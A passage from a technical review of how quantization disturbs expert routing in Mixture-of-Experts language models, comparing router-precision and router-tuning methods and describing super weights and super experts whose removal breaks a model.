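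**Bit width.** There is a simple reason to expect routing's share to fall as rounding gets coarser. Suppose the typical size of the rounding error is $\varepsilon$. The direct error in each expert's output is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so its square is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The number of swaps is also roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, as long as margins are spread evenly near zero, but each swap changes the output by a fixed amount: the difference between two experts. The squared error from swaps is then proportional to $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$, and with some constant $c$, routing's share is

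$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{c\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2} = \frac{c}{c + \varepsilon}$$

This share approaches one for very fine rounding and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. Felicio's results fit this pattern, as do the drop for Mixtral from 52% at 3 bits to 4% at 1.5 bits and Gu's results with real cache software, where the share fell from 19% at 4 bits to 13% at 3 bits and 9% at 2 bits. Ma and colleagues report a related effect without quantization. Their training program and text-generating program differed only by tiny numerical differences, yet the KL divergence between the two programs' predictions fell significantly when the training program reused the routes chosen by the text-generating program.

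In Gu's simulated cache, by contrast, routing's share rose from 31% to 58% as the total damage grew to 5.4 times its original size, and was still 54% at 11.7 times. Bit width also cannot explain why Chen and colleagues found a larger share at 3 bits than Sakthivel and colleagues did at 4, since the formula predicts a smaller share at 3 bits. The amount of damage cannot explain the difference either, because NLL rose by about the same amount for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and OLMoE in these two experiments.

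Sakthivel and colleagues recorded only which experts were selected, so the original routers presumably supplied the gating weights in their replay. The other experiments also transferred the router's scores or logits, so their measures of routing damage included changes in gating weights. This difference could account for part of the fourfold gap between Sakthivel and colleagues' 0.0023 and Gu's 0.0092, both measured in full-precision OLMoE. But Gu also quantized the cache and used different text, and restoring all the logits in the 1.5-bit Mixtral recovered only a small share of the lost quality. None of these studies ran the same transplant with and without the gating weights, which would test their effect directly.

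Gu reports that 99.8% of the net routing damage fell on tokens whose expert set changed in at least one layer. This doesn't rule out gating weights as a cause, because with 16 layers, most tokens probably have a changed set somewhere, and their gating weights change too.

In all three complete sets of runs, changed routing accounted for a larger share of the lost quality when the quantized model received the routes than when the original did. The difference was 9 percentage points for Mixtral, 14 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and 11 for OLMoE with a quantized cache, where the share nearly doubled. Even if the share doubled in Sakthivel and colleagues' experiment as well, it would be only about 5%.

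Swaps account for almost the same share of the lost quality in Mixtral, which has a few large experts, as in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which has many small ones, although one might expect them to matter more in Mixtral. With the same simulated cache, Gu found shares of 29% in Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model with shared experts, and 41% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 27–31% in OLMoE.

Gu also tested renormalization, which Qwen3-30B-A3B applies to its gating weights and OLMoE does not. Switching each model to the other's convention changed the size of the routing damage by a factor of 7 to 10, but restoring the original routes still recovered 48% of the total loss in OLMoE and 60% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Differences between models therefore seem too small to explain a range from 3% to 53%.

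For 4-bit weights, the most relevant evidence is Gu's lower bound of about 12% and Felicio's counts, which imply 14–28%. Restoring the original routes would probably recover between a tenth and a quarter of the lost quality, and weight error probably causes most of the rest. The 2.7% estimate is probably too low for a deployed model, because it comes from a model with intact weights and seems to leave out the gating weights. The evidence that changed routing accounts for about half of the loss at 3 bits comes from a single pair of experiments on heavily damaged models.

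### When one expert can replace another

Sakthivel and colleagues conclude from their result that experts are substitutable, meaning that a token loses little if it goes to its ninth-ranked expert instead of its eighth, because the two do nearly the same thing. An experiment by Chen and Yao seems to contradict this. They changed how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B picks its eight experts out of 256, without quantizing anything, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

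| Routing rule | Perplexity | NLL increase |
|---|---|---|
| normal top-8 selection | 6.64 | 0 |
| normal selection, equal gating weights | 9.95 | 0.40 |
| eight experts sampled by router probability | 27.22 | 1.41 |
| eight experts chosen uniformly at random | 117.39 | 2.87 |

Selecting experts at random multiplied perplexity by almost 18. Even sampling them according to the router's own probabilities did several times as much harm as ignoring the gating weights. Chen and Yao conclude that this model effectively requires exact top-k selection and that approximate routing methods would be catastrophic.

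Both findings can be true because the interventions replace very different shares of the selected experts. A random set of eight experts out of 256 contains on average only $8 \times 8 / 256 = 0.25$ of the original eight, so it replaces 97% of the selection in every layer. Sampling by router probability keeps only one or two of the original eight, because together they account for 18% of the total probability. Quantizing weights to 4 bits replaced only 7–10% of the selected experts in the models described earlier, and most of the replacements had ranked just below the cut-off.

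The effect of changed routing on a layer's output depends on which experts are replaced, as well as how many. *HDA-MoE* (2026), a study of how to spread experts across many processors, includes a test on four models that replaces one selected expert with one ranked just below the cut-off. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the layer's new output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the old, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Replacing the top-ranked expert changed the output more, but quantization rarely displaces that expert.

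Even at a similarity of 0.949, two vectors of equal length differ by $\sqrt{2(1 - 0.949)} = 0.32$ of their length, so a single swap can change the layer's output by about a third. The model tolerates this partly because the output is only one of many additions to the token vector. Another reason, suggested by Gu's results, is that many of these changes happen to improve the prediction.

The number of affected layers also makes a large difference. *UniPool* (2026) reports the effect of random routing in one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy on a set of tasks fell from 67.9% to 66.3% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 54.2% to 53.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 73.0% to 72.1% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A single deep layer can therefore lose almost all of its learned routing while accuracy drops by one to two points. Chen and Yao, by contrast, randomized all 40 layers at once, including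 the early ones.

Sending a token to a different expert may do less harm when the experts are smaller. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compares small models trained with 8, 16, 32 and 64 experts per layer, keeping total size and computation per token fixed. Near-ties between experts rose from 2.7% of routing decisions with 8 experts to 23.3% with 64. With more experts, changing how the training work was divided among processors, which slightly alters the arithmetic, rerouted more tokens but did not make the models' outputs diverge more. However, these experts could adapt to the new routes as training continued, which the experts of a finished, quantized model cannot do.

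Even swaps between nearly tied experts can reduce quality substantially when there are many of them. *HDA-MoE* also compares methods that deliberately reroute tokens to use the hardware better. One of them, Cache-prior, raised perplexity by 57% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, even though it kept every token's top-ranked expert. The same method raised perplexity by only 3–4% in Mixtral, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen2-57B-A14B.

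## Does it help to keep the router in high precision or realign it?

Engineers can protect a model's routing by leaving the routers at 16 bits, or realign it by tuning the routers or the rounding on calibration data until the quantized model's choice of experts is closer to the original's. Leaving the routers at 16 bits takes almost no extra memory, but the evidence is mixed on whether this improves predictions. Realignment has recovered between almost none and about half of the lost quality, depending on the method, the model and the precision.

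### What it costs to exempt the router

Storing the 12.6 million router weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B at 16 bits instead of 4 adds 18.9 MB, or 0.12%, to a 15.3 GB model. Memory traffic grows by a larger percentage because the chip reads every router for each token but only a sixteenth of the experts. Each token uses 3.3 billion weights, which take up 1.65 GB at 4 bits, and keeping the routers at 16 bits adds about 1.1% to that.

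Routers make up an even smaller share of older models, between 0.002% and 0.022% of the weights in the four that Chen and colleagues quantized. They left the routers at their original precision because quantizing them would save so little memory. Red Hat AI made the same choice in its 4-bit release of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fu and colleagues instead round the routers to 8 bits in their main experiments.

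Quantization software sometimes keeps routers in high precision by accident, as when bitsandbytes left the routers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 16 bits. Sakthivel and colleagues also warn that version 5 of the transformers library packs a layer's experts into one array, which bitsandbytes does not quantize. A model loaded as 4-bit can therefore still have 16-bit experts.

### Exact routers, worse predictions

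Leaving OLMoE's routers at 16 bits reduced the drift in its expert choices by a fifth, as described earlier. It also made the model's predictions worse. Sakthivel and colleagues found the same reversal at both precisions they tried:

| Precision of other weights | Routers | Jaccard drift | NLL increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | quantized | 0.0488 | 0.0031 |
| 8 bits | 16 bits | 0.0442 | 0.0048 |
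| 4 bits | quantized | 0.1140 | 0.0872 |
| 4 bits | 16 bits | 0.0910 | 0.0979 |

At 4 bits, exempting the routers raised NLL by 0.0107, which raises perplexity by about 1%. This increase is small, but it is hard to explain through swapped experts. In the same study, applying all of the 4-bit model's expert changes to the original model raised its NLL by only 0.0023. If that increase is proportional to drift, undoing a fifth of the drift should have lowered NLL by about 0.0005. The increase from exempting the routers was about twenty times as large as this expected decrease.

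One possible explanation is that the router's precision also affects the gating weights. OLMoE does not renormalize these weights, so an error in the logits can change the experts' total contribution. Another is that the routers' rounding errors may, by chance, offset some of the errors from earlier layers, so removing the rounding errors does harm.

The result could be due to chance, because bitsandbytes always rounds a given matrix the same way, so every run contained the same rounding errors. Sakthivel and colleagues give no confidence interval for the change in NLL. At 8 bits, the change is also no larger than the one from lowering bitsandbytes's threshold for protecting large activations. Lowering the threshold protected more activations, but the NLL increase still grew from 0.0031 to 0.0050.

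A result from one model and one quantizer can show that more faithful routing does not guarantee better predictions, but not that 16-bit routers usually do harm. A second experiment on OLMoE suggests the opposite. Fu and colleagues quantized everything except the routers to W3A4 with DuQuant, an existing method, and varied the routers' precision.

| Router precision | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | Average accuracy on five tests |
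|---|---|---|---|
| W3A4 | 11.09 | 13.95 | 62.33 |
| W4A4 | 10.94 | 13.68 | 63.00 |
| W8A8 | 10.77 | 13.59 | 63.30 |

The original model has a perplexity of 7.49 on WikiText-2, so raising the routers from W3A4 to W8A8 recovered about 7% of the lost NLL. Part of this gain may come from the activations, since the last step also gives the router a more precise copy of each token vector. Fu and colleagues did not test 16-bit routers, and neither study repeated the other's quantization method. Still, 16-bit routers are a sensible default because they take up only 19 MB in a 30-billion-parameter model, though they are unlikely to fix the routing.

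Most of the drift comes from errors upstream of the router, so keeping the attention blocks in higher precision may help more. Chen and colleagues quantized only the attention blocks of Mixtral 8x7B, at widths from 2 to 8 bits. Both perplexity and the number of changed expert selections fell steeply from 2 to 4 bits and slowly after that. Attention holds about 3% of this model's weights, so giving it 4 bits when the experts have 2 raises the average by only 0.06 bits. Their smallest models therefore average 2.06 bits per weight.

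### Tuning the router to distorted inputs

A 16-bit router still receives distorted token vectors. Chen and colleagues therefore change the router's weights so that it gives roughly the original logits for the distorted vectors. They work through the model from the first layer to the last, using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2. In each layer they

1. quantize the attention block,
2. run the calibration text through the partly quantized model and tune the router until its logits match the original model's, and
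3. quantize the experts, whose errors then reach the next layer.

Because of this order, each router adapts to the errors of everything before it, including the experts of earlier layers. The tuning takes one to three minutes, while GPTQ, which Chen and colleagues use for the rounding, takes 1.3 to 1.75 hours on the same GPU.

Let $x$ be a token's vector in the original model and $\hat{x}$ its vector in the quantized one. Let $w_i$ be the original router row for expert $i$ and $w'_i$ the tuned row. The tuning minimizes

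$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S_K} \left(w_i \cdot x - w'_i \cdot \hat{x}\right)^2$$

where $S_K$ contains the $K$ experts with the highest original logits. $K$ is larger than $k$, the number of experts that actually run. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which selects 6 of 64 experts, Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20.

If all 64 experts are included instead, most of the error comes from experts that have no chance of being selected. Almost all of the experts that dropped out at 2 bits stayed in the top 16, but those 16 contributed only 29% of the total squared error. In the earlier four-expert example, errors of −0.03 and +0.03 were enough to swap the experts beside the cut-off, but they add only 0.0018 to the sum of squares. An error of 0.5 on an expert far below the cut-off adds 0.25 without changing which experts are selected.

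The loss over all experts still helped Qwen1.5-MoE, lowering its perplexity at 2.06 bits from 9.92 to 9.02. This was about half of the improvement from the restricted loss, which reached 8.30. In Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 16 experts per layer, the loss over all experts gave no improvement.

Setting $K$ too close to $k$ also reduced accuracy, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. It may also be that the loss then excludes the experts just below the cut-off, so tuning can push one of them above it. At 3.03 bits, the choice of $K$ made little difference.

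The next table compares plain GPTQ with GPTQ plus router tuning. The fifth column gives the share of the loss that tuning recovered, calculated after converting the perplexities to NLL. Accuracy is the average over eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Bits | Perplexity, GPTQ | Perplexity, tuned | Lost NLL recovered | Accuracy, GPTQ | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
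| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.06 | 5.51 | 5.09 | 22% | 62.56 | 66.31 | 72.64 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2.06 | 5.32 | 5.22 | 7% | 64.45 | 65.03 | 69.62 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 2.06 | 8.27 | 7.99 | 14% | 54.88 | 57.05 | 61.38 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 2.06 | 9.92 | 8.30 | 56% | 57.76 | 59.52 | 64.72 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.03 | 4.16 | 4.14 | 6% | 68.92 | 72.21 | 72.64 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 3.03 | 4.28 | 4.24 | 13% | 68.12 | 68.49 | 69.62 |
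| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 3.03 | 6.82 | 6.71 | 35% | 59.33 | 61.22 | 61.38 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3.03 | 7.69 | 7.50 | 40% | 62.21 | 62.89 | 64.72 |

Tuning helped in every case, but perplexity and accuracy give different estimates of how much. For Mixtral at 3.03 bits, it reversed only 6% of the increase in NLL but recovered almost 90% of the lost accuracy. It recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy on tests that require Mixtral to write out an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3.03-bit model's score rose from 52.3 to 55.3, compared with 58.3 for the original. On HumanEval, which tests whether the model can write working programs, it rose from 40.8 to 46.3, compared with 59.2 for the original.

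The router retraining in *GEMQ*, described earlier, drops the original logits as a target and fits the routers to the quantized experts instead.

### Matching the routing distribution

Fu and colleagues tune the router's rounding. They give the original and rounded routers the same token vectors, then choose the scales and zero-points that minimize the squared error in the logits and the KL divergence between the two sets of softmax weights. Computing the KL divergence over only the $k$ selected experts worked best, raising OLMoE's average accuracy at W4A4 from 66.69 to 67.97. Computing it over all 64 experts gave 67.19.

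The method corrects the error from rounding the router's weights, which a 16-bit router doesn't have. Its effect on perplexity is correspondingly small. Across four settings on OLMoE, it reversed 0.5% to 3% of the increase in NLL from quantization. Average accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.3 points, but at W4A4 more than half of the gain came from WinoGrande, one of the five tests.

Most of EAQuant's advantage over DuQuant comes from another component, which smooths extreme activations. With that component in place at W3A4, aligning the router added only 0.07 points on OLMoE and 0.14 on DeepSeek-MoE-16B.

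### Preserving order and margins

A router can reproduce its original logits closely and still choose a different expert, because the choice depends on the differences between logits. Park and colleagues' method, VSRAQ, therefore includes these differences in its loss. One term of the loss is $(\hat{m} - m)^2$, where $m$ is the original router margin and $\hat{m}$ is the gap between the same two experts' logits after quantization. If quantization lowers the logit just above the cut-off by 0.03 and raises the one just below it by 0.03, a margin of 0.05 becomes −0.01 and the term equals 0.0036. Adding 0.5 to every logit contributes nothing to this term because it changes neither the margin nor the choice of experts.

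Another term penalizes changes in the order of the selected experts, which leave the same experts running but alter their gating weights. VSRAQ also matches the selected experts' logits and, for routers that use a sigmoid, their scores, giving the most weight to scores near 0.5.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Park and colleagues tune the router through the rounding process. They add their loss to AutoRound, which learns how to round each transformer layer's weights so that the layer's output stays close to the original. The finished model has the same size and speed as one made with AutoRound alone.

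The experiments used two models with sigmoid routers: Solar-Open-100B, with 102 billion parameters, and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which replaces much of the attention with another mechanism, Mamba. NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format for both weights and activations. Each score for written answers is the average of three tests in which the model reasons in text before answering.

| Model and format | Measure | Original | AutoRound | With top-k loss | With VSRAQ |
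|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, W4A16 | perplexity | 6.06 | 7.12 | 6.87 | 6.81 |
| Solar, W4A16 | written answers | 73.62 | 72.19 | 71.66 | 73.22 |
| Solar, NVFP4 | perplexity | 6.06 | 7.22 | 7.10 | 6.90 |
| Solar, NVFP4 | written answers | 73.62 | 61.78 | 63.86 | 64.43 |
| Nemotron, NVFP4 | perplexity | 10.36 | 10.79 | 10.78 | 10.70 |
| Nemotron, NVFP4 | written answers | 73.64 | 69.10 | 69.47 | 70.92 |

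VSRAQ reversed 21–28% of the increase in NLL that AutoRound caused. On multiple-choice tests it gained at most 0.3 points, partly because AutoRound had lost little there. The gains were larger on written answers, which Park and colleagues attribute to the build-up of routing errors described earlier. Even so, Solar in NVFP4 remained nine points below the original model.

The top-k loss in this comparison is Park and colleagues' version of Chen and colleagues' loss, and it covers only the $k$ selected experts. Chen and colleagues found that such a narrow loss works poorly and used a $K$ three to five times as large, so the comparison may underrate their older method.

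The evidence for the order and margin terms is also mixed. Adding them improved perplexity in both NVFP4 settings but worsened it from 6.72 to 6.81 for Solar at W4A16. VSRAQ did make expert selection more consistent. In the layer where it helped most, the overlap between the original and quantized selections was 11% higher than with AutoRound alone.

### Looking ahead to the next router

A layer's experts come after its router, so their rounding errors first affect routing in the following layer, and a loss computed only on the current router doesn't measure them. As it quantizes each layer, *DREAM-MoE*, by Park, Lee and Kim, also checks how the layer's output changes the next router's choices. Chen and colleagues let the next router adapt to the errors after they have occurred, whereas DREAM-MoE tries to choose a rounding that disrupts that router less. It also preserves more margins than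 VSRAQ does, covering pairs of selected experts as well as pairs on either side of the cut-off.

The method had the best average accuracy in five of six settings (three models, each with 3-bit and 4-bit weights) and the lowest perplexity in five of the six. *Two papers discussing quantization methods specialized for MoE LLMs*, a summary by Park, Lee and Kim published by their company, Nota AI, gives the 4-bit accuracies. The method raised accuracy over the strongest baseline for each model from 39.46 to 40.54, from 49.64 to 50.25 and from 64.06 to 66.27. The summary doesn't name the models or baselines, or separate the effect of looking ahead from that of the extra margins.

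### Aligning only the tokens whose output changes

Many changes of expert barely affect the model's predictions, so the effort of correcting all of them is partly wasted. *SRA-MoE*, from the same 2026 workshop, proposes comparing the model's predictions before and after quantization and aligning the router mainly on tokens whose predictions changed noticeably. Park and colleagues report that these made up about 49% of tokens at 4 bits and 57% at 3 bits.

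On one model quantized to 3 bits, selective alignment scored 72.08 on a reasoning test, against 69.58 for alignment on all tokens. It scored 55.42 against 52.50 on a second reasoning test, and 67.17 against 64.73 on a general knowledge test. All four reasoning scores are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each reasoning test had 240 graded answers. The gains would then be six and seven answers, which could easily be chance. The general knowledge score also favors selective alignment, but confirming its advantage over alignment on all tokens would take larger tests.

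A changed prediction may also come from rounding errors in the experts rather than from routing, and SRA-MoE selects those tokens too.

### Can a model tell which swaps did harm?

All of these methods run before deployment, while the original model is still available for comparison. During inference, a quantized model could in principle detect and correct doubtful routing decisions, but it would need a way to identify which ones to correct from its own values alone.

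Gu tested whether the router's scores contain this information, again using OLMoE with a quantized cache. Gu measured this by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

As noted earlier, thin margins pick out the token with changed experts about 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.772). Among tokens whose experts had changed, however, the margin distinguished harmful changes from helpful ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.490).

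More elaborate predictors did no better. Gu trained several, including a neural network and a predictor that also used recent routing history, on 2,553 tokens whose experts had changed. The most thorough had 80 inputs, including the margins from all 16 layers. The predictors' AUCs ranged from 0.504 to 0.522, with confidence intervals that included 0.5. This may be because the router's scores for the two experts are almost equal at a near-tie, and whether the swap helps depends on the next word, which is not among the router's inputs.

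Gu then restored the original routes for selected tokens. Choosing tokens by their margin recovered 3.6% of the routing damage in OLMoE, while choosing the same number at random recovered 8.4%. Even choosing tokens known to have been harmed recovered only 8.9%. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B the figures were 4.3%, 6.1% and 8.4%, in the same order. Knowing which tokens were harmed helps so little partly because Gu identified them by restoring every route at once, and restoring only a few routes has different effects.

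These results are evidence against using router scores to correct individual swaps at run time. A predictor that uses the full token vectors might still work, and Gu did not repeat the test with quantized weights. The results also don't apply to the calibration methods, because those can use the original model.

When Gu softened the jump between experts at near-ties, tokens that swaps had harmed improved by 0.043 in NLL, but tokens that swaps had helped got worse by 0.047, and the net gain was close to zero. This suggests that preventing swaps indiscriminately has limited value, because it also prevents helpful ones. The larger gains from router tuning may therefore come partly from better gating weights, but none of the alignment studies measured that contribution separately.

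Supplying the original routes for only the opening stretch of a text can help. When Gu did this, it recovered 23% of the routing damage in OLMoE and 46% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, but only 2% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the confidence interval includes zero.

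## Why can a few weights or experts decide whether the model works?

Nearly all later computation in a large model depends on the signals produced by a handful of weights, so setting one of them to zero can turn the model's output into gibberish. In MoE models, these weights sit inside a few experts, and skipping those experts can be just as destructive. Most other single errors do little harm, and even sending a token to a different expert often improves the prediction.

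### A single weight in Llama-7B

These weights lie in the last of the three matrices that make up a feed-forward block or an expert. For an input vector $x$, the block computes

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each number and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, called the down-projection, turns $h$ into a vector $y$ that the model can add to the token vector. Each element of $y$ is a sum, $y_j = \sum_k W_{jk} h_k$. If one input $h_k$ and the weight $W_{jk}$ are both far larger than the rest, their product accounts for almost all of $y_j$.

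Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, use this fact to find what they call super weights. They run a single prompt through a model, record the largest input and output of every down-projection, and look for a layer where both spike. The positions of the input and output spikes give the weight's column $k$ and row $j$, respectively. They then zero that weight and repeat the search until the largest activations subside. In Llama-7B, an early dense model (one without experts) from Meta, both spikes occur in layer 2 and identify the weight in row 3968 and column 7003. Most of the models they examined have at most three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six.

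Researchers tested how much the super weight matters by zeroing it in Llama-7B and, separately, zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | WikiText-2 perplexity | NLL increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.11 | 5.67 | 0 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22 | 6.08 | 0.07 |
| super weight zeroed | 35.14 | 1,211 | 5.36 |
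| super weight zeroed, its largest output restored | 50.09 | 721 | 4.84 |

Guessing would score about 30 on these tests. The damaged model also favours common function words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

The last row of the table shows a test of whether the super weight matters only because of the one enormous value it creates. Yu and colleagues restored that value by hand and concluded that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower. On two of the seven tests, the repaired model's scores match the original's to two decimals, which looks like a copying error because its other scores are far below the original's. On the remaining five tests, the recovery is 31%, and only 10% of the increase in NLL was reversed.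 So the weight must also matter through its smaller effects on other tokens.

The model depends more on what the weight does than on that particular weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes the same collapse in the dense model OLMo-1B and repairs it by training a small patch to one row of the matrix. The patch recovered around 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original weight.

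### Why size alone does not identify a super weight

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion on ten dense models. In five, they deleted the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models collapsed. In the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights instead, which had no effect.

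| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published positions | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | published positions | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | published positions | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | published positions | 1 | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | published positions | 3 | 7.44 | infinite |
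| Llama-3.1-8B | size | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | size | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | size | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | size | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | size | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

Some of the harmless weights were large. Those in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a large weight is not necessarily a super weight, and their results support this. They also suggest that some modern models may have no super weights, but the experiment can't show this because they never zeroed the weights that cause the spikes in those models.

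Llama-3.2-1B is a counterexample. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) located four of its weights by their spikes, and zeroing them made the model repeat meaningless fragments. Nobody has published the same check for the Qwen and Gemma models in the table.

Spikes narrow billions of weights down to a few candidates, but only removing a candidate shows whether the model depends on it. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts they tried, but zeroing two weights is enough to break the model.

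### From the router to the attention sink

In MoE models, Su and colleagues traced the same kind of signal to a few experts, which they call super experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of them, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from zero): experts 68, 92 and 82. The signal builds up on the first token of the text:

1. The routers give the first token exceptionally high scores for these experts. Other tokens' scores are spread much more evenly.
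2. Inside each super expert, an outlier weight in the down-projection multiplies an input that is already large. All three weights write to the same element of the token vector, number 940 of 2,048, so the value there grows over three layers into a massive activation.
3. Later blocks add comparatively little to that element, so the massive activation remains in the token vector through almost all of the following layers.
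4. The attention blocks in those layers direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever it means. A token that draws attention in this way is called an attention sink.

The router's high scores are presumably also well above the other experts' scores, so small logit errors are unlikely to send the first token to a different expert. In Mixtral, a single expert in layer 1 does the whole job.

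*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why massive activations appear at the first token in dense models. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text, which steers its vector toward one direction. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first but rarely did so in later positions.

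The feed-forward block then amplifies that direction. For these tokens $\sigma$ leaves its input almost unchanged, so each element of $h$ is a product of two linear functions of $x$. In the elements that spike, the output is approximately

$$y_j \approx \lambda_j\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $s$ is the shared direction and $\lambda_j$ is a very large constant. Doubling the token's component along $s$ quadruples the output. Tokens that don't point along $s$ get almost no amplification, which is why so few tokens have massive activations.

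The massive activation affects attention through normalization, which rescales the token vector to a standard length before each block. Most current models do this by dividing the vector by its length and multiplying it by the square root of its number of elements. Suppose a vector has 2,048 elements, one equal to 1,000 and the others equal to 1. Its length is 1,001, so normalization turns the 1,000 into 45.2 and each 1 into 0.045. The normalized vector keeps almost nothing specific to the token, so the attention block receives nearly the same vector in every text. Sun and colleagues found that many attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, have learned to respond to this constant vector.

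A constant target is useful because a head's attention weights come from a softmax and must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read must still attend to some token. According to Su and colleagues, the sink's value vector, which is what a head reads from a token, is unusually small. Attending to the sink therefore adds almost nothing to the result.

An expert can have a large effect by changing only the first token's vector. Every later token attends to the first one, so the change alters attention throughout the text.

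### Which experts count as super experts

Su and colleagues run sample text through the model and record $a_{l,e}$, the largest absolute value that the down-projection of expert $e$ in layer $l$ produces. An expert is a super expert if

$$a_{l,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{l,e} > \tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad l \in L$$

Here $P_{99.5}$ is the value that 99.5% of experts stay below, $a_{\max}$ is the largest value in the model, and $L$ is the set of layers in which massive activations form.

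In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three super experts reach 744, 540 and 430. The fourth-largest value is 63.5, below the threshold of 74.4. Lowering the threshold to 7% of the maximum, or 52, still gives the same three experts even though 63.5 exceeds it, so the fourth must lie outside $L$.

The layer condition matters because some experts in the last layer also produce very large values, but skipping three of them in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. As with single weights, a large value matters only if it arises early, where the rest of the network can depend on it.

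The same three experts meet the rule on English, Chinese, mathematical, programming, legal and medical text. They also meet it in four released versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, including the base model and one trained for long reasoning. An engineer can therefore identify them once for a whole family of models.

### What happens without them

Su and colleagues measured how much models depend on super experts by skipping those experts whenever the router selected them. As controls, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts, drawn either from the whole model or only from the layers that contain super experts.

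| Model | Experts skipped | Original perplexity | Without super experts | Without random experts | Without random experts, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 | 8.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.86 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

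The increases in NLL are 1.93, 0.53, 0.48 and 0.44. Skipping one expert in Mixtral did more harm than Chen and colleagues found from rounding the whole model to about two bits per weight.

Perplexity still understates the damage. DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason in text before answering, had the smallest increase in NLL, but its average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.64 to 1.81. When random experts were skipped instead, it scored 75.53 and 75.51. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 69.37 to 4.02 on a similar set of tests when it reasoned before answering. Its score fell less, from 70.22 to 55.00, when it answered nine mostly multiple-choice tests without reasoning first.

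Long answers suffer most because the damaged models fall into loops. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, almost every response repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Unfinished answers get no credit, which also explains why DeepSeek-R1 scored only 5.05% on GPQA, a four-option science test on which guessing would score about 25%.

The random controls show that most experts are individually dispensable, but the controls are not perfectly matched to the super experts. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token, while an ordinary expert processes only a small share. A random draw would contain hardly any shared experts, so part of the collapse in that model may come from losing those five. This objection doesn't apply to Qwen3-30B-A3B or Mixtral, which have no shared experts.

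In Qwen3-30B-A3B, zeroing one weight in each of the three super experts is enough to break the model. Su and colleagues found that the model then repeats itself. In an independent test published by the company Ceramic AI, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) zeroed weights in the same three experts and got incoherent output. Wesel also zeroed candidate weights in three other MoE models, and all three still wrote coherent text. Either those models have no single point of failure, or the search missed it. Their activation spikes remained after Wesel zeroed every candidate, which suggests that the spikes came from somewhere else.

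Qwen3's training balances the load across experts over a large batch of text at once, which allows individual experts to specialize more. Wesel suggests that this is why Qwen3 is different, but testing that guess would require training large models with and without this kind of balancing.

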